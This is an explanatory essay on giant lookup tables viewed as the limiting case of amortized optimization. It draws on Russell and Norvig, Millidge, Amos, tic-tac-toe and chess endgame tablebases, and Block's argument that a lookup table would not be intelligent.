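# Giant lookup tables as the limiting case of amortized optimization

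## Policies, lookup tables and the question they raise

A giant lookup table is an imaginary computer program that stores one response for every possible input. When it receives an input, it finds the matching entry, returns the response stored there and does nothing else. A table filled with a perfect chess player's moves would play perfect chess, and one filled with a thoughtful person's replies could hold a conversation until its entries ran out. Nobody could build such a table at any interesting size, but mathematicians and philosophers have argued about it since the 1950s, at first because it challenges the idea that intelligence is a matter of behaviour. It also challenges attempts to define an optimizer, meaning something that steers towards results that score well by some measure.

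### One function, two programs

A mathematical function pairs every input with exactly one output. Multiplication, for example, pairs 7 and 8 with 56. The definition doesn't specify how to get from 7 and 8 to 56, and there is usually more than one way.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *GAZP vs. GLUT*, gives the example of a program that needs the product of two whole numbers between 1 and 100. The programmer can write a routine that multiplies the numbers at every call. Or she can work out all 10,000 products beforehand and store them in a grid, so that the program finds 7 × 8 by reading the entry in row 7, column 8. Both programs compute the same function, but the multiplication happens at runtime in the first, while somebody is using the program, and at build time in the second, while somebody is constructing it.

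Yudkowsky notes that programmers do sometimes want such a table, though not for multiplication. A table is useful when a program will call a function many times and the function has few possible inputs, or when computing time is plentiful at start-up and scarce afterwards. It is wasteful for a program that will only ever need fifty products, because building it takes 10,000 multiplications. A program can also combine storage with computation. Because 7 × 8 equals 8 × 7, the table can shrink to 5,050 entries if the program puts the smaller number first before each lookup, which adds slightly to the computation.

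With square roots, the trade has gone the other way, from lookup to computation. Russell and Norvig note in the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that a five-line calculator program for Newton's method replaced the huge printed tables that engineers and schoolchildren used before the 1970s. To find the square root of 2, the program starts from a guess, say 1, and repeatedly averages the guess with 2 divided by the guess, which gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142. The same program works for numbers that the tables didn't list.

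### Policies and the agents that follow them

A policy is a function that assigns an action or response to every input, or to every history of inputs. The history matters because a good reply to "why?" depends on what came before it.

Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. Its agent function, or policy, is an abstract mapping from each possible history of perceptions to an action. Its agent program, which runs on a physical device, is one way of computing that function. Most of the disagreement about giant tables depends on whether people have the function or the program in mind.

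Their example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. A simple policy is to suck if the square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. As a table, this policy has four rows for the first perception (on A and clean, move right; on A and dirty, suck; and likewise for B), sixteen for histories of two perceptions, and about 1.4 million in total for all histories of up to ten. As a program, it takes three lines. The program can be that short because the policy depends only on the current perception, which leaves four cases, and because the action for a dirty square is the same on A and B.

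Russell and Norvig's table-driven agent makes no use of such regularities. At each step, it adds its new perception to a record of everything it has perceived, looks up the whole record in a table, and returns the action listed there. Turning the vacuum cleaner into a chess player requires a new table but no change to the program. This makes it the simplest program for any policy, as long as the agent has a limited lifetime and a limited range of perceptions, so that the table is finite. If the policy involves chance, the rows must hold probabilities, and the program must use them to choose an action at random. A giant lookup table is a table-driven agent with a row for every possible sequence of perceptions.

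Russell and Norvig point out that an experimenter could in principle build this table for any agent, without knowing how the agent works, by trying every possible sequence of perceptions and recording what it does. So for every agent, however complex, there is a table-driven agent with the same policy.

Russell and Norvig call the table-driven approach to building agents "doomed to failure". Their reasons mostly concern the size of the table, but they also point out that even with a small table, the designer still has no guidance about what to put in the rows. The table-driven program doesn't supply good actions, so something else has to find them first. They concede that once the rows are right, the agent does what its designer wanted.

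### Objectives, search and the puzzle

We need a standard to judge which rows of a table are right. An objective function provides one by giving each outcome a score, so that outcomes can be ranked. For the vacuum cleaner, Russell and Norvig suggest one point for every clean square at every time step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps. They define a rational agent as one that always chooses the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived so far and the knowledge its designer built in. They claim that sucking up dirt and otherwise changing squares is a rational policy if clean squares stay clean and the layout is known in advance. If the agent loses a point for each movement, the same policy does badly, because the agent keeps moving between the two squares after both are clean.

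This notion of rationality applies to the policy, regardless of how the agent arrives at its actions. Russell and Norvig say explicitly that doing the right thing conceptually means that every entry in the table is correct. They also remark that the three-line vacuum program is rational even though it contains no representation of the score.

Some programs contain an objective and use it to search, which here means generating candidate answers and selecting among them by that objective. A planner searches over courses of action, using a model of the world to predict where each would lead. Russell and Norvig discuss planners as goal-based agents and regard this kind of decision-making as fundamentally different from rules that map perceptions directly to actions, because it involves considering the future.

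A taxi in a town with twenty junctions always drives to the railway station. Either a planner or a lookup table could control it. At each junction, the planner uses a map to list the possible routes, adds up their lengths, and takes the first turn of the shortest. The table has twenty rows, each of the form "at junction 7, turn left". If someone filled in the table by running the planner once from each junction, both methods would produce the same turns, and a passenger could not tell which one was in use.

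The difference does show when the destination changes. Russell and Norvig observe that a goal-based agent only needs to be given the new destination, whereas an agent that runs on fixed rules needs a new set of rules. But the builder of the table can make the destination part of the input and write out 400 rows instead of twenty, so that the table covers trips to any junction. The table becomes giant as the builder does the same for roadworks, rain and anything else the planner's inputs might include.

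So a planner and a table can share exactly the same policy, yet only the planner seems to work anything out. The planner compares routes while the passenger waits. In the other taxi, the routes were compared earlier, perhaps on a different machine, and only the results are on board. Working out a good response when the input arrives is usually called direct optimization, and doing that work in advance is called amortized optimization.

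### Where neural networks fit

The puzzle matters in practice because most of the systems that people now call artificial intelligence are neural networks, and it isn't obvious whether to count those as planners or as tables. The operations researcher Warren Powell, in *Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, puts them in the same class as lookup tables. The class contains every policy that maps the present state directly to a decision, while policies in his other three classes have to solve an optimization problem first.

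A neural network is a function built as a chain of simpler functions, or layers. In the notation of the textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a network with *n* layers computes

f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))),

where each layer turns one list of numbers into another. What the layers do depends on a large stock of adjustable numbers, the network's parameters or weights, and training sets these before anyone puts the network to use. Boyd-Graber, in *Multilayer Networks*, a set of lecture slides, gives a standard recipe. Start with small random weights. For each training example, take half the squared distance between the network's output h(x) and the correct answer y. Average this over the *m* examples and add a penalty for large weights:

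J = (1/m) Σ ½‖h(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² + (λ/2) Σ W².

Here W stands for the individual weights and λ for how heavily the penalty counts. Training adjusts the weights to minimize J, the objective function. The chapter *Policy Function Approximations and Policy Search* describes this kind of fitting as a search for the best parameter values. After training, the weights ordinarily stay fixed, and using the network means passing an input through its layers.

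A trained network is like the table in that an optimization process shaped it at build time, and at runtime it may only be giving out the results. In other respects it looks more like the five-line square-root program. It has far fewer parameters than a full table of its inputs would have rows, and it produces outputs for inputs that were not in its training examples. Powell's classification describes such a network from outside, as something that "maps the state directly to a decision", so it doesn't settle what happens between the first layer and the last. A long enough chain of layers might carry out something like a planner's comparison of routes, and finding out whether trained networks do so requires looking inside them.

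### Intelligent, or an optimizer?

People have asked two separate questions about the giant table. The older one is whether it is intelligent. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Six years later, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, in their preface to *Automata Studies*, treated this proposal as a definition of thinking and used a lookup table to show a disadvantage of it. They wrote that one could in principle build a machine that holds "arbitrarily chosen responses" to every stimulus it might ever receive, and that merely looks up its response to any situation, past history included, in a "dictionary". With a suitable dictionary, the machine would surely satisfy Turing's definition but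 would not fit the usual intuitive concept of thinking.

Their machine is a table-driven agent, though they don't call it that, and it too looks up the whole history. The words "arbitrarily chosen" matter because the same machine would run just as well on a dictionary of nonsense. The philosopher Jack Copeland quotes the passage in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper. He adds that several philosophers have since rediscovered the objection, and that the credit usually goes to Ned Block, whose 1981 version is the source of the name "Blockhead" for such a machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block uses "intelligent" to mean something like having thought or reason, not the quality that one person has more of than another.

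The newer question is whether the table is an optimizer, and answering the older question of whether it thinks does not settle this. A phone's route-finder generates routes, scores them and keeps the best, so it is an optimizer if anything is, yet hardly anyone would say it thinks. Thinking without optimizing is a less clear-cut case, but someone following a story is certainly thinking, and it would be a stretch to say that she is selecting anything by a score.

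There are four kinds of answer to the newer question. On a behavioural account, being an optimizer depends only on what a system does or would do, so either both the planner and its table twin are optimizers or neither is. On a structural account, it depends on the algorithm the system runs, so the planner counts as an optimizer and the table seems not to. A historical account ties a system's purpose to what systems of its kind were selected for. On a causal-origin account, the optimization in a system's behaviour belongs to whatever process fixed that behaviour, which for the taxi's twenty rows would be the planner that somebody ran to fill them in.

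## How a table arises as a limit of amortized optimization

Amortizing a cost means spreading it over many uses. If a café buys a coffee machine for £3,000 and sells 30,000 cups, the machine costs ten pence a cup. Programmers can spread the work of finding good answers in the same way, as the builder of the taxi's table did. A giant table is an extreme case of this, though it isn't obvious which extreme it represents.

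### Direct and amortized optimization

The word "amortized" came to this subject from statistics. In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge used it to classify AI systems by how they optimize. His standard example of a direct optimizer is a board game program that, on each turn, builds a new tree of possible moves and replies from the current position and uses it to choose a move. An amortized optimizer uses a dataset of solved problems to learn a map from problems to solutions, then applies the map to new problems.

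His formulas come from statistical inference, so an example may help. A statistician wants to estimate a student's ability from her exam answers, x. The exact probabilities are too hard to calculate, so he looks for the closest match within a family of simpler distributions, such as bell curves, and describes his choice by a few numbers θ, say the curve's centre and width. The direct method does this for one exam paper at a time:

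θ* = argmin_θ KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)].

Here argmin_θ means "the value of θ that makes what follows as small as possible". The simpler distribution is q, the statistical model relating abilities to answers is p, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution matches another. The amortized method minimizes something else:

φ* = argmin_φ E_D[L(θ*, f_φ(x))].

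D is a dataset of exam papers, each paired with an estimate θ* computed in advance. The map f_φ might be a neural network with weights φ. L penalizes any difference between the map's estimate and the one in the dataset, and E_D is the average over the dataset. After training, the statistician gets an estimate for a new paper by passing it through the network once.

Readers pointed out that Millidge had printed a maximum where these formulas have a minimum. One commenter also noted that the first formula compares a distribution over abilities with a joint distribution over abilities and answers, when it should use p(θ | x), the distribution over abilities given the answers. For a fixed exam paper the two versions differ only by a constant, log p(x), so they have their minimum in the same place. The same commenter wondered why a definition of direct optimization should mention inference at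 all, when the main example is a program choosing a move. In the plainer version they suggested, a direct optimizer picks the available answer with the lowest loss on the present problem, while an amortized optimizer evaluates a map that serves for all problems, whose parameters somebody chose earlier by minimizing an average loss.

Other commenters raised borderline cases. One asked what the fundamental difference was between direct and amortized optimization, since a language model that always outputs its highest-scoring next word is taking a maximum at runtime. The scores come from a fitted map, however, and all that remains for runtime is to compare them. Another asked how to classify a system that solves a problem by writing a program to solve it, since the system searches over programs and the program it finds may do anything. Millidge expected capable systems to mix the two methods,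 for instance by using a learned map to suggest promising moves to a planner. He also acknowledged that a fitted map might contain a direct optimizer, which matters for definitions of optimization that depend on a system's internal workings.

### Objectives, losses and the amortization gap

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives definitions that cover inference, robot control and much else. Each input x poses a problem, which is to find the answer y with the lowest cost c(y; x):

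y*(x) ∈ argmin_y c(y; x).

The symbol ∈ appears because several answers may tie for best. For the taxi, x is the junction and the destination, y is a route, and c is its length. An amortized method adds a probability distribution p(x) over inputs, which gives how often each trip comes up; a map f_φ that predicts the best answer, which Amos calls the amortization model; and a loss for training the map.

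There are two main kinds of loss. A regression-based loss compares the map's answers with known best answers:

L_reg = E_x ‖y*(x) − f_φ(x)‖².

An objective-based loss skips the known answers and measures the cost of whatever the map proposes:

L_obj = E_x c(f_φ(x); x).

Regression suits cases in which the solutions are already available and the goal is to reproduce them faster. According to Amos, it can fail when an input has several best answers. If turning 90 degrees left or right is equally good, and the training data contain both, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is to go straight on. Regression also treats two errors of the same size alike, even if one adds a minute to the journey and the other an hour. An objective-based loss avoids both problems, but minimizing it can lead to an answer that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, and often requires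 the gradient of c, the direction in which the cost changes fastest.

Amos calls a map fully amortized if it does not use the objective at runtime. A semi-amortized map does use it, typically by proposing a first answer and then improving it in several small steps toward lower c. Amos's terms therefore allow for degrees of amortization, while Millidge's two names suggest a sharp division.

Amos illustrates how much time amortization can save with a network trained on images of handwritten digits, where each image requires solving an inference problem. For a batch of 1,024 such problems, the amortized map took 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Since these problems must be solved again at every training step, he estimates that amortization could cut training from a month to a few hours.

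The map's answers may be worse than the best ones, though, and the average shortfall is the amortization gap:

G(φ) = E_x[c(f_φ(x); x)] − E_x[min_y c(y; x)].

As *Meta-Amortized Variational Inference and Learning* (2019) explains, the amortization gap arises from fitting one map to the whole dataset instead of optimizing for each example separately. A single map has to compromise between examples unless it is flexible enough to suit them all. In statistics, *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) distinguishes this gap from the approximation gap, the distance between the truth and the best answer the chosen family allows. If a student's true distribution has two peaks, for example, no bell curve will match it. Closing the amortization gap therefore gives the best answers available within the family, which may still be poor.

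### From a fitted map to a table

Suppose there are N possible inputs, x₁ to x_N, with optimal answers y*₁ to y*_N. If a map has far fewer than N parameters, a typical parameter affects the answers to many inputs. Training the statistician's network on one exam paper therefore changes its estimates for other papers, which can improve or worsen them.

Now give the map one free parameter per input, so that

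f_φ(xᵢ) = φᵢ.

The "parameter" φᵢ can be a chess move or a whole paragraph, depending on what form the answers take. Adjusting φ₇ changes only the answer for x₇.

Next, train this map on data that cover every input and give its optimal answer. The average loss is

Σᵢ p(xᵢ) L(y*ᵢ, φᵢ).

Each φᵢ appears in exactly one term of the sum, so minimizing the whole sum amounts to minimizing N terms separately. Each term is smallest when φᵢ = y*ᵢ. The trained map therefore returns the optimal answer to every input, and the amortization gap is

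Σᵢ p(xᵢ) [c(y*ᵢ; xᵢ) − c(y*ᵢ; xᵢ)] = 0.

The program is a giant lookup table. At runtime it identifies its input and returns the parameter stored for it, without generating candidates or evaluating c.

Every assumption in this derivation matters. Having one parameter per input lets each answer be set independently. With N − 1 rows, two inputs would have to share a row, and if their best answers differed, at least one would get the wrong answer. The training answers must be optimal because the table reproduces them exactly. A chess table filled with club players' moves would repeat their blunders, and the gap would equal the average amount by which those moves fall short of the best ones.

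The data must cover every input because each row is trained only on its own input. If x₇ is missing from the data, φ₇ never appears in the loss, and training leaves it at its starting value. The table then returns an arbitrary value for x₇, or nothing. The python-chess documentation page *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing* specifies an error for a position that the tables do not contain, which is safer than returning an arbitrary value. A neural network would still give some answer for a missing input, possibly a good one. The gap can be zero even when the row for x₇ is missing, because the average gives no weight to an input with probability zero.

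The input must also contain everything on which the best answer depends. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) showed when a common map from observations to estimates can match a separate fit for every hidden quantity. This is possible for simple hierarchical models, which are a broad class. Their examples of models for which it is impossible include hidden Markov models, in which each observation comes from a hidden state and each hidden state depends on the one before. Two identical observations in such a model can call for different estimates because the observations around them differ, but a map from single observations must give both the same estimate. Adding rows to a table of single observations wouldn't help, because the rows would have to list whole histories, as they do for Russell and Norvig's table-driven agent.

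### In what sense the table is a limit

The table is the end of a series of map families that starts with a few parameters and adds more at each step, so that each family includes the previous one. The smallest achievable gap never rises along the series, and it reaches zero at the latest when every input has its own parameter. It may well reach zero earlier. The vacuum cleaner's three-line program, for example, gives the right action for all 1.4 million histories because the right actions follow a simple pattern. The table would be just as accurate if the correct answers were random.

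But statisticians normally mean something else by amortization. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes non-amortized inference as optimizing a separate set of parameters for each observation, and amortized inference as optimizing a single set for a function that serves them all. By that usage, the table is non-amortized inference carried out in advance and saved. *Modeling Item Response Theory with Stochastic Variational Inference* (2021), which deals with exam data like the statistician's, lists two benefits of amortization that a table lacks: the number of parameters no longer grows with the number of observations, and a well-fitted function could handle observations that were not in the training data.

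Amos's definitions lead to the same conclusion. He notes that training a map with one input, whose only parameter is its answer, is the same as solving that problem with an ordinary step-by-step optimizer. If we train an N-row table with the objective-based loss, each problem changes only its own row's parameter, so we are running N separate direct optimizations side by side.

*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) describes amortized learning as reusing computation, or assumptions about the world, that many tasks share. In the paper's example, a model of moving objects on different planets can keep the laws of motion and adapt only the strength of gravity. A table of trajectories for every planet would share nothing between planets and would reuse computation only when a query was repeated.

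A lookup table is the limit of amortization in terms of precomputation, because it leaves no optimization for runtime. But it shares nothing between different problems, so it doesn't generalize. For example, an exam with 100 true-or-false questions has 2¹⁰⁰ possible answer sheets, about 10³⁰, and two students will rarely hand in the same one. Almost all the computation used to build a table of estimates for every sheet would go to sheets that no student hands in, while the computation used to train a network can be shared across all the students who take the exam.

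Millidge considered a different limit, in which computing power is infinite. A direct optimizer then finds the optimal answer. An amortized optimizer, he argued, finds the exact posterior given its dataset, meaning the probabilities that a perfect statistician would assign to each answer after seeing the data. If the data are games between children, this gives a table of the probabilities that children play each move in each position, and more computing power won't turn it into a table of good moves. His example was a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100. Its training data contain no such textbook, only present-day people's guesses about the future, so modelling the data more accurately would bring the model closer to those guesses. Perfect fitting gives a table of optimal answers only if the dataset already contains them.

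One commenter replied that this depends on how the computing power is used. A system that learns by trial and error would spend most of it on gathering more experience. With unlimited experience, its dataset would include the solutions that a direct optimizer would find, unless its method of exploring ruled them out. It would then learn to produce those solutions. This seems right, as the table illustrates, because the two limits differ when the dataset is fixed but agree when the builder has enough computing power to obtain a complete set of solutions.

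Another commenter objected to the safety conclusions Millidge drew from his distinction. Millidge had argued that amortized systems should be more predictable because they tend to stay close to the behaviour in their training data. The commenter replied that any behaviour can be described as a distribution to fit, so if present systems are predictable, the reason must be how their particular architectures generalize. A table filled in by a perfect planner supports the commenter's point, because it never departs from its data yet does everything the planner would have done, including anything harmful.

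### Tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough to work through completely. If X goes first and play stops when someone wins, the players can reach 5,478 different positions, counting the empty board. The game is over in 958 of them, so a table that plays for both sides needs 4,520 rows, each containing one move.

A direct optimizer with no memory tries every legal move and every possible reply until every line of play has finished. From the empty board, this gives a tree of 549,946 nodes, where a node is a position together with the sequence of moves that led to it. The optimizer tries 549,945 moves before playing its first. After each player has moved once, it searches again, trying about 7,600 moves on average, and its later searches are tiny. If it plays first, it tries around 558,000 moves over a whole game, and it repeats all of this in the next game.

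One way to fill in the table is to run this search separately for each of the 4,520 rows, which means trying 2,121,015 moves. This is wasteful because the search from the empty board already passes through all the other positions and reaches most of them many times by different routes.

Backward induction avoids the repetition by starting from the end. The builder gives every finished board a score of 1 if X has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if O has won. A board with one empty square allows only one move, so it gets the score of the board that this move produces. With two empty squares it is O's turn, and the board gets the lower of the two scores that O can reach. In general, for a position s and the positions s′ that one move can produce,

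V(s) = max V(s′) if it is X's turn, and V(s) = min V(s′) if it is O's turn.

The row for s stores a move that achieves this score. By the time the builder reaches the empty board, which scores 0, she has dealt with each position once and tried 16,167 moves, less than a hundredth of the number separate searches would require.

The claim that a table shares nothing between problems holds only for the finished table, where erasing one row wouldn't affect the others. During construction, the entries share a lot of work, because the score of one position is used to compute the scores of the positions before it.

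Whether a table is worth building depends on how often people will use it. Let B be the cost of building it, s the cost of a direct search and r the cost of a lookup. Each use of the table saves s − r, so the table pays for itself once the number of uses n satisfies

n > B / (s − r).

This assumes that a lookup takes less computation than a search, and it ignores storage. If we count only the moves tried, building the table by backward induction takes 16,167, far fewer than the 549,945 needed to search for the first opening move, so the table saves work from that move on. Building the table by separate searches takes 2,121,015 moves. Searching during play takes about 558,000 per game, so this table breaks even during the fourth game (2,121,015 divided by 558,000 is about 3.8). It breaks even this early because every game begins from the empty board, which is one of the rows that take the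 most moves to search.

Without that kind of repetition, the formula is much less favourable. If all N rows take the same work to solve and the builder solves them separately, then B = Ns, and the table has to answer more queries than it has rows before it saves any work. A giant table could never answer that many. A builder needs either a few inputs that recur often or a method like backward induction that solves each row with little work.

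The table also covers only the positions that legal play can reach. Each of the nine squares can hold X, O or nothing, which gives 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and most of them have no row. Given a board with four Xs and no Os, a search program can still look for O's best reply, but the table has no entry to look up.

### Chess endgames

Chess players use real tables of this kind, called endgame tablebases. A tablebase covers every legal position with up to a certain number of pieces, including kings, apart from a few details such as castling rights. For each position, it gives the result under perfect play and a measure of how far away the win is.

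Programmers build tablebases by retrograde analysis, which is backward induction adapted to a game in which positions can recur. The program first marks every checkmate position as lost for the player to move. A position is won if any move from it leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move from it leads to a position won for the opponent. The program applies these rules repeatedly until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws.

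The order of construction matters because captures and promotions turn one kind of endgame into another. A capture leaves fewer pieces, so a builder of eight-piece tables needs the seven-piece tables first. A pawn that reaches the far side becomes another piece, so endgames without pawns must come before endgames with one pawn, and so on. According to Lichess' *Op1*, a post by a free chess website, promotions make the endgame of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn depend on 175 other eight-piece endgames. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce the number to 8, but some entries would be wrong because a knight or a rook is occasionally the better choice.

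Chess tablebases are complete up to seven pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, counts 423,836,835,667,331 seven-piece positions. Building the tables took five months and two machines, one of which had more than a terabyte of memory. In one position, White can force a winning capture only after 1,034 half-moves, or 517 turns each. The files occupy 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. A simple list would need at least one bit per position to distinguish wins from other results, so the files must exploit regularities among the entries. Real tablebases are therefore compressed, and reading one takes some computation.

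Tablebases also leave a little optimization for runtime, because they generally store a value for each position, not a move. When a user asks about a position, the Lichess server also looks up the positions that follow from it, and choosing a move means comparing their values. This is a one-move search with an objective, so the system is semi-amortized in Amos's terms. Storing the best move in every row could remove this step without changing the play. Chess engines mix lookup and search further. According to revoof, they often consult the tables during their own searches to decide which endgames to aim for.

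Different kinds of endgame tables have different objectives built into their entries, so what counts as perfect play depends on the table. Some tables count the moves to checkmate. Others, including the newest Lichess tables, count the moves to checkmate or to a capture or promotion that keeps the win. A player who follows either measure may run into the fifty-move rule, which lets either player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The Syzygy tables use a measure designed to avoid this where possible.

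There are about 3.8 × 10¹⁶ legal positions with eight pieces, nearly a hundred times as many as with seven. In 2025, Lichess began working with Marc Bourzutschky to put tables for part of this set online. The tables cover positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote unless something is captured first. These positions can be solved without the rest of the eight-piece set, because every move either leaves the pawns facing each other or makes a capture that leads to a seven-piece position. The tables take up about 69 terabytes and contain some 5 × 10¹⁴ positions. These make up only 1.3 per cent of the legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endgames that arise in actual games.

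One of these positions comes from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov. Analysts took about thirty years to establish that exactly one move saved the game for Black, and anybody can now look it up instantly. Lichess does not expect a full set of eight-piece tables soon, and a game of chess starts with 32 pieces. In *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a 2026 post on a computer-chess forum, a programmer presents software that could in principle build the set on ordinary hardware with enough disk space and 128 gigabytes of memory. The programmer apparently doesn't expect anyone to finish before the end of 2030.

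## Block's argument that a table is not intelligent

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued that a lookup table would not be intelligent at all, even if it could hold a sensible conversation about anything. Few people think a chess tablebase understands chess, even though its answers about endgames are perfect. They might give a conversational table more credit, because chess is a much narrower skill than conversation.

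### Psychologism and its rival

Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He holds that two systems could behave alike in every situation they meet or could have met, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all, because they process information differently. Psychologism about intelligence is roughly analogous to a structural account of optimization.

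Its rival is behaviourism, which holds that being intelligent means behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways. Before attacking it, Block looks for its best formulation. The crudest version defines intelligence as passing Turing's test, so a machine that fails because of some mishap counts as unintelligent. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass the test solves that problem but still depends entirely on the judge, who may recognize a truly intelligent machine by its machine-like style or be fooled by a stupid one. Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words. It ranks "father" above "everybody", so "My father is afraid of everybody" gets a stock question about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, a later textbook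 chapter, Block describes a 1991 contest in Boston, which he helped referee, where five of the ten judges took a version of ELIZA for a human.

So Block drops the judge. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can define which replies are "sensible" without using mental terms, though he doubts that they can.

The standard objections to behaviourism about other mental states motivate the next improvement, which replaces dispositions with capacities. Someone who wants an ice cream will reach for one only if he recognizes it as an ice cream and doesn't mind owing a favour, so his behaviour depends on his other beliefs and desires. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, and a paralysed person may be in pain without moving. Block observes that a disposition to act intelligently is likewise not necessary for intelligence, since a clever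 machine might believe that acting cleverly was against its interests. Such cases don't show that the disposition is insufficient, because although a person can pretend perfectly to be in pain, it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being so.

Roughly, a disposition is a set of conditionals of the form "if input i occurs, the system produces output o". The conditionals for a capacity also specify an internal state, as in "if the system is in state s and input i occurs, it produces o". The state might include working hands and a willingness to answer, and a behaviourist can describe it in physical terms. The paralysed person has no disposition to type replies but keeps the capacity. Block arrives at what he calls the neo-Turing Test conception, which defines intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the capacity to respond sensibly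 to any sequence of remarks. None of the standard objections refutes this definition, so he needs a new counterexample.

### The string-searcher and the tree-searcher

The new counterexample is a machine that converses by typing for up to an hour. People type at a limited speed on a limited number of keys, so there are only finitely many strings of sentences that anyone could type in that time. The programmers list them all and keep those that read as a conversation in which the second party always makes sense. Nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the first party asks for it. To make the replies convincing, Block suggests, the programmers might imagine how a particular person, such as his Aunt Bertha, would respond.

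At runtime, the judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random, and types that string's second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one at random, and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is up.

Block calls this machine a string-searcher, but it only looks for a matching entry. The programmers chose the replies in advance by throwing out the conversations that made no sense.

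A second version, the tree-searcher, stores one reply to each remark the judge could make at each point in the conversation. In the textbook chapter, where the aunt is called Bubbles, Block imagines a judge who begins with "Explain general relativity". The machine follows the branch for that exact sentence and types the stored reply: "Ask my nephew, he's the professor." The judge then types "xyxyxyxyxyxyxy!" This has a branch too, and the reply is roughly that her nephew had warned her about weird messages. Suppose the judge asks on his third turn what his first question was. The programmers will have stored "Something about relativity, dear" at this point, and something else on the branches where he began by asking about football. The machine answers correctly without keeping a separate record of the first question, because its position in the tree already depends on that question.

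The tree-searcher needs much less storage than the string-searcher. Suppose the judge can make only three different remarks, each remark always has two sensible replies, and a conversation lasts three turns. The string-searcher has to store 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 conversations of six sentences each, while the tree-searcher stores 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 replies. The computer scientist McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, notes that the machine can find its place in the tree from the judge's remarks alone, because these determine its replies. The tree-searcher is therefore a table-driven agent, with one row for each history of remarks. McDermott also points out that a convincing table must store the timing of each reply, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

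In a forum comment signed NedBlock (2010), Block explained that the programmers answer every sequence of letters and spaces the judge could type in the time remaining, so they don't have to guess the judge's interests. Some of these sequences describe a laser, and others describe similar devices that would break the laws of physics.

Block thinks that the same method could control a robot in every situation, not just a typed conversation. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for that reason. But there are only finitely many such pictures, and so finitely many sequences of them in a given time. If an intelligent being can have such senses, programmers could in principle list everything it might perceive, with a response to each.

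### The steps of the argument

With its premises numbered, the argument runs as follows.

1. If the neo-Turing Test conception is correct, anything with the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever a judge might say is intelligent.
2. A string-searcher is logically possible and would have this capacity.
3. A string-searcher would not be intelligent.
4. So the neo-Turing Test conception is incorrect.
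5. A string-searcher could have the same behavioural capacities as an intelligent being.
6. If two systems have the same behavioural capacities but only one is intelligent, the difference lies in how they process information.
7. So psychologism is true.

The first premise applies the definition. The second is also conceptual, and depends on the finite number of typable strings and the concession that someone can define "sensible". The machine would be too big to build, but that doesn't affect the argument, because Block takes the neo-Turing Test conception to be a claim about the concept of intelligence, and one conceivable exception refutes such a claim.

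Block admits that he hasn't quite shown the fifth premise, because a machine could make sense throughout without responding as any real person would. But the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say. The sixth premise, about where to look for an explanation, is open to challenge because the two systems also differ in other ways, such as where their replies came from.

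The third premise rests on intuition. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and expects the reader to agree once she knows how it works. McDermott, who rejects the argument, concedes that nearly everyone who hears it accepts its conclusion. But not all philosophers find such cases obvious. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a computer on Mars that controls a human body with no brain. The computer holds a vast but finite list of conditionals that specify what a typical human would do, given each past history and present stimulation. Peacocke judges that the body has no beliefs or desires, but Byrne calls this debatable. He adds that the distance to Mars is a distraction, because our considered opinion should be the same if the computer were brain-sized and inside the skull.

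Block's conclusion rules out one kind of processing without requiring any other. He makes this point with another story about Martians, who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists from the two planets discover that Martian minds work very differently from human ones, as if two teams of engineers had made different design choices throughout. For instance, a machine that draws inferences from English sentences could apply its rules to the English directly, or first translate everything into an artificial language that makes the rules simpler. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent because their minds have a different design. Psychologism doesn't commit him to that, since he can deny that string-searchers are intelligent while accepting any number of other designs.

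### Echoes and conduits

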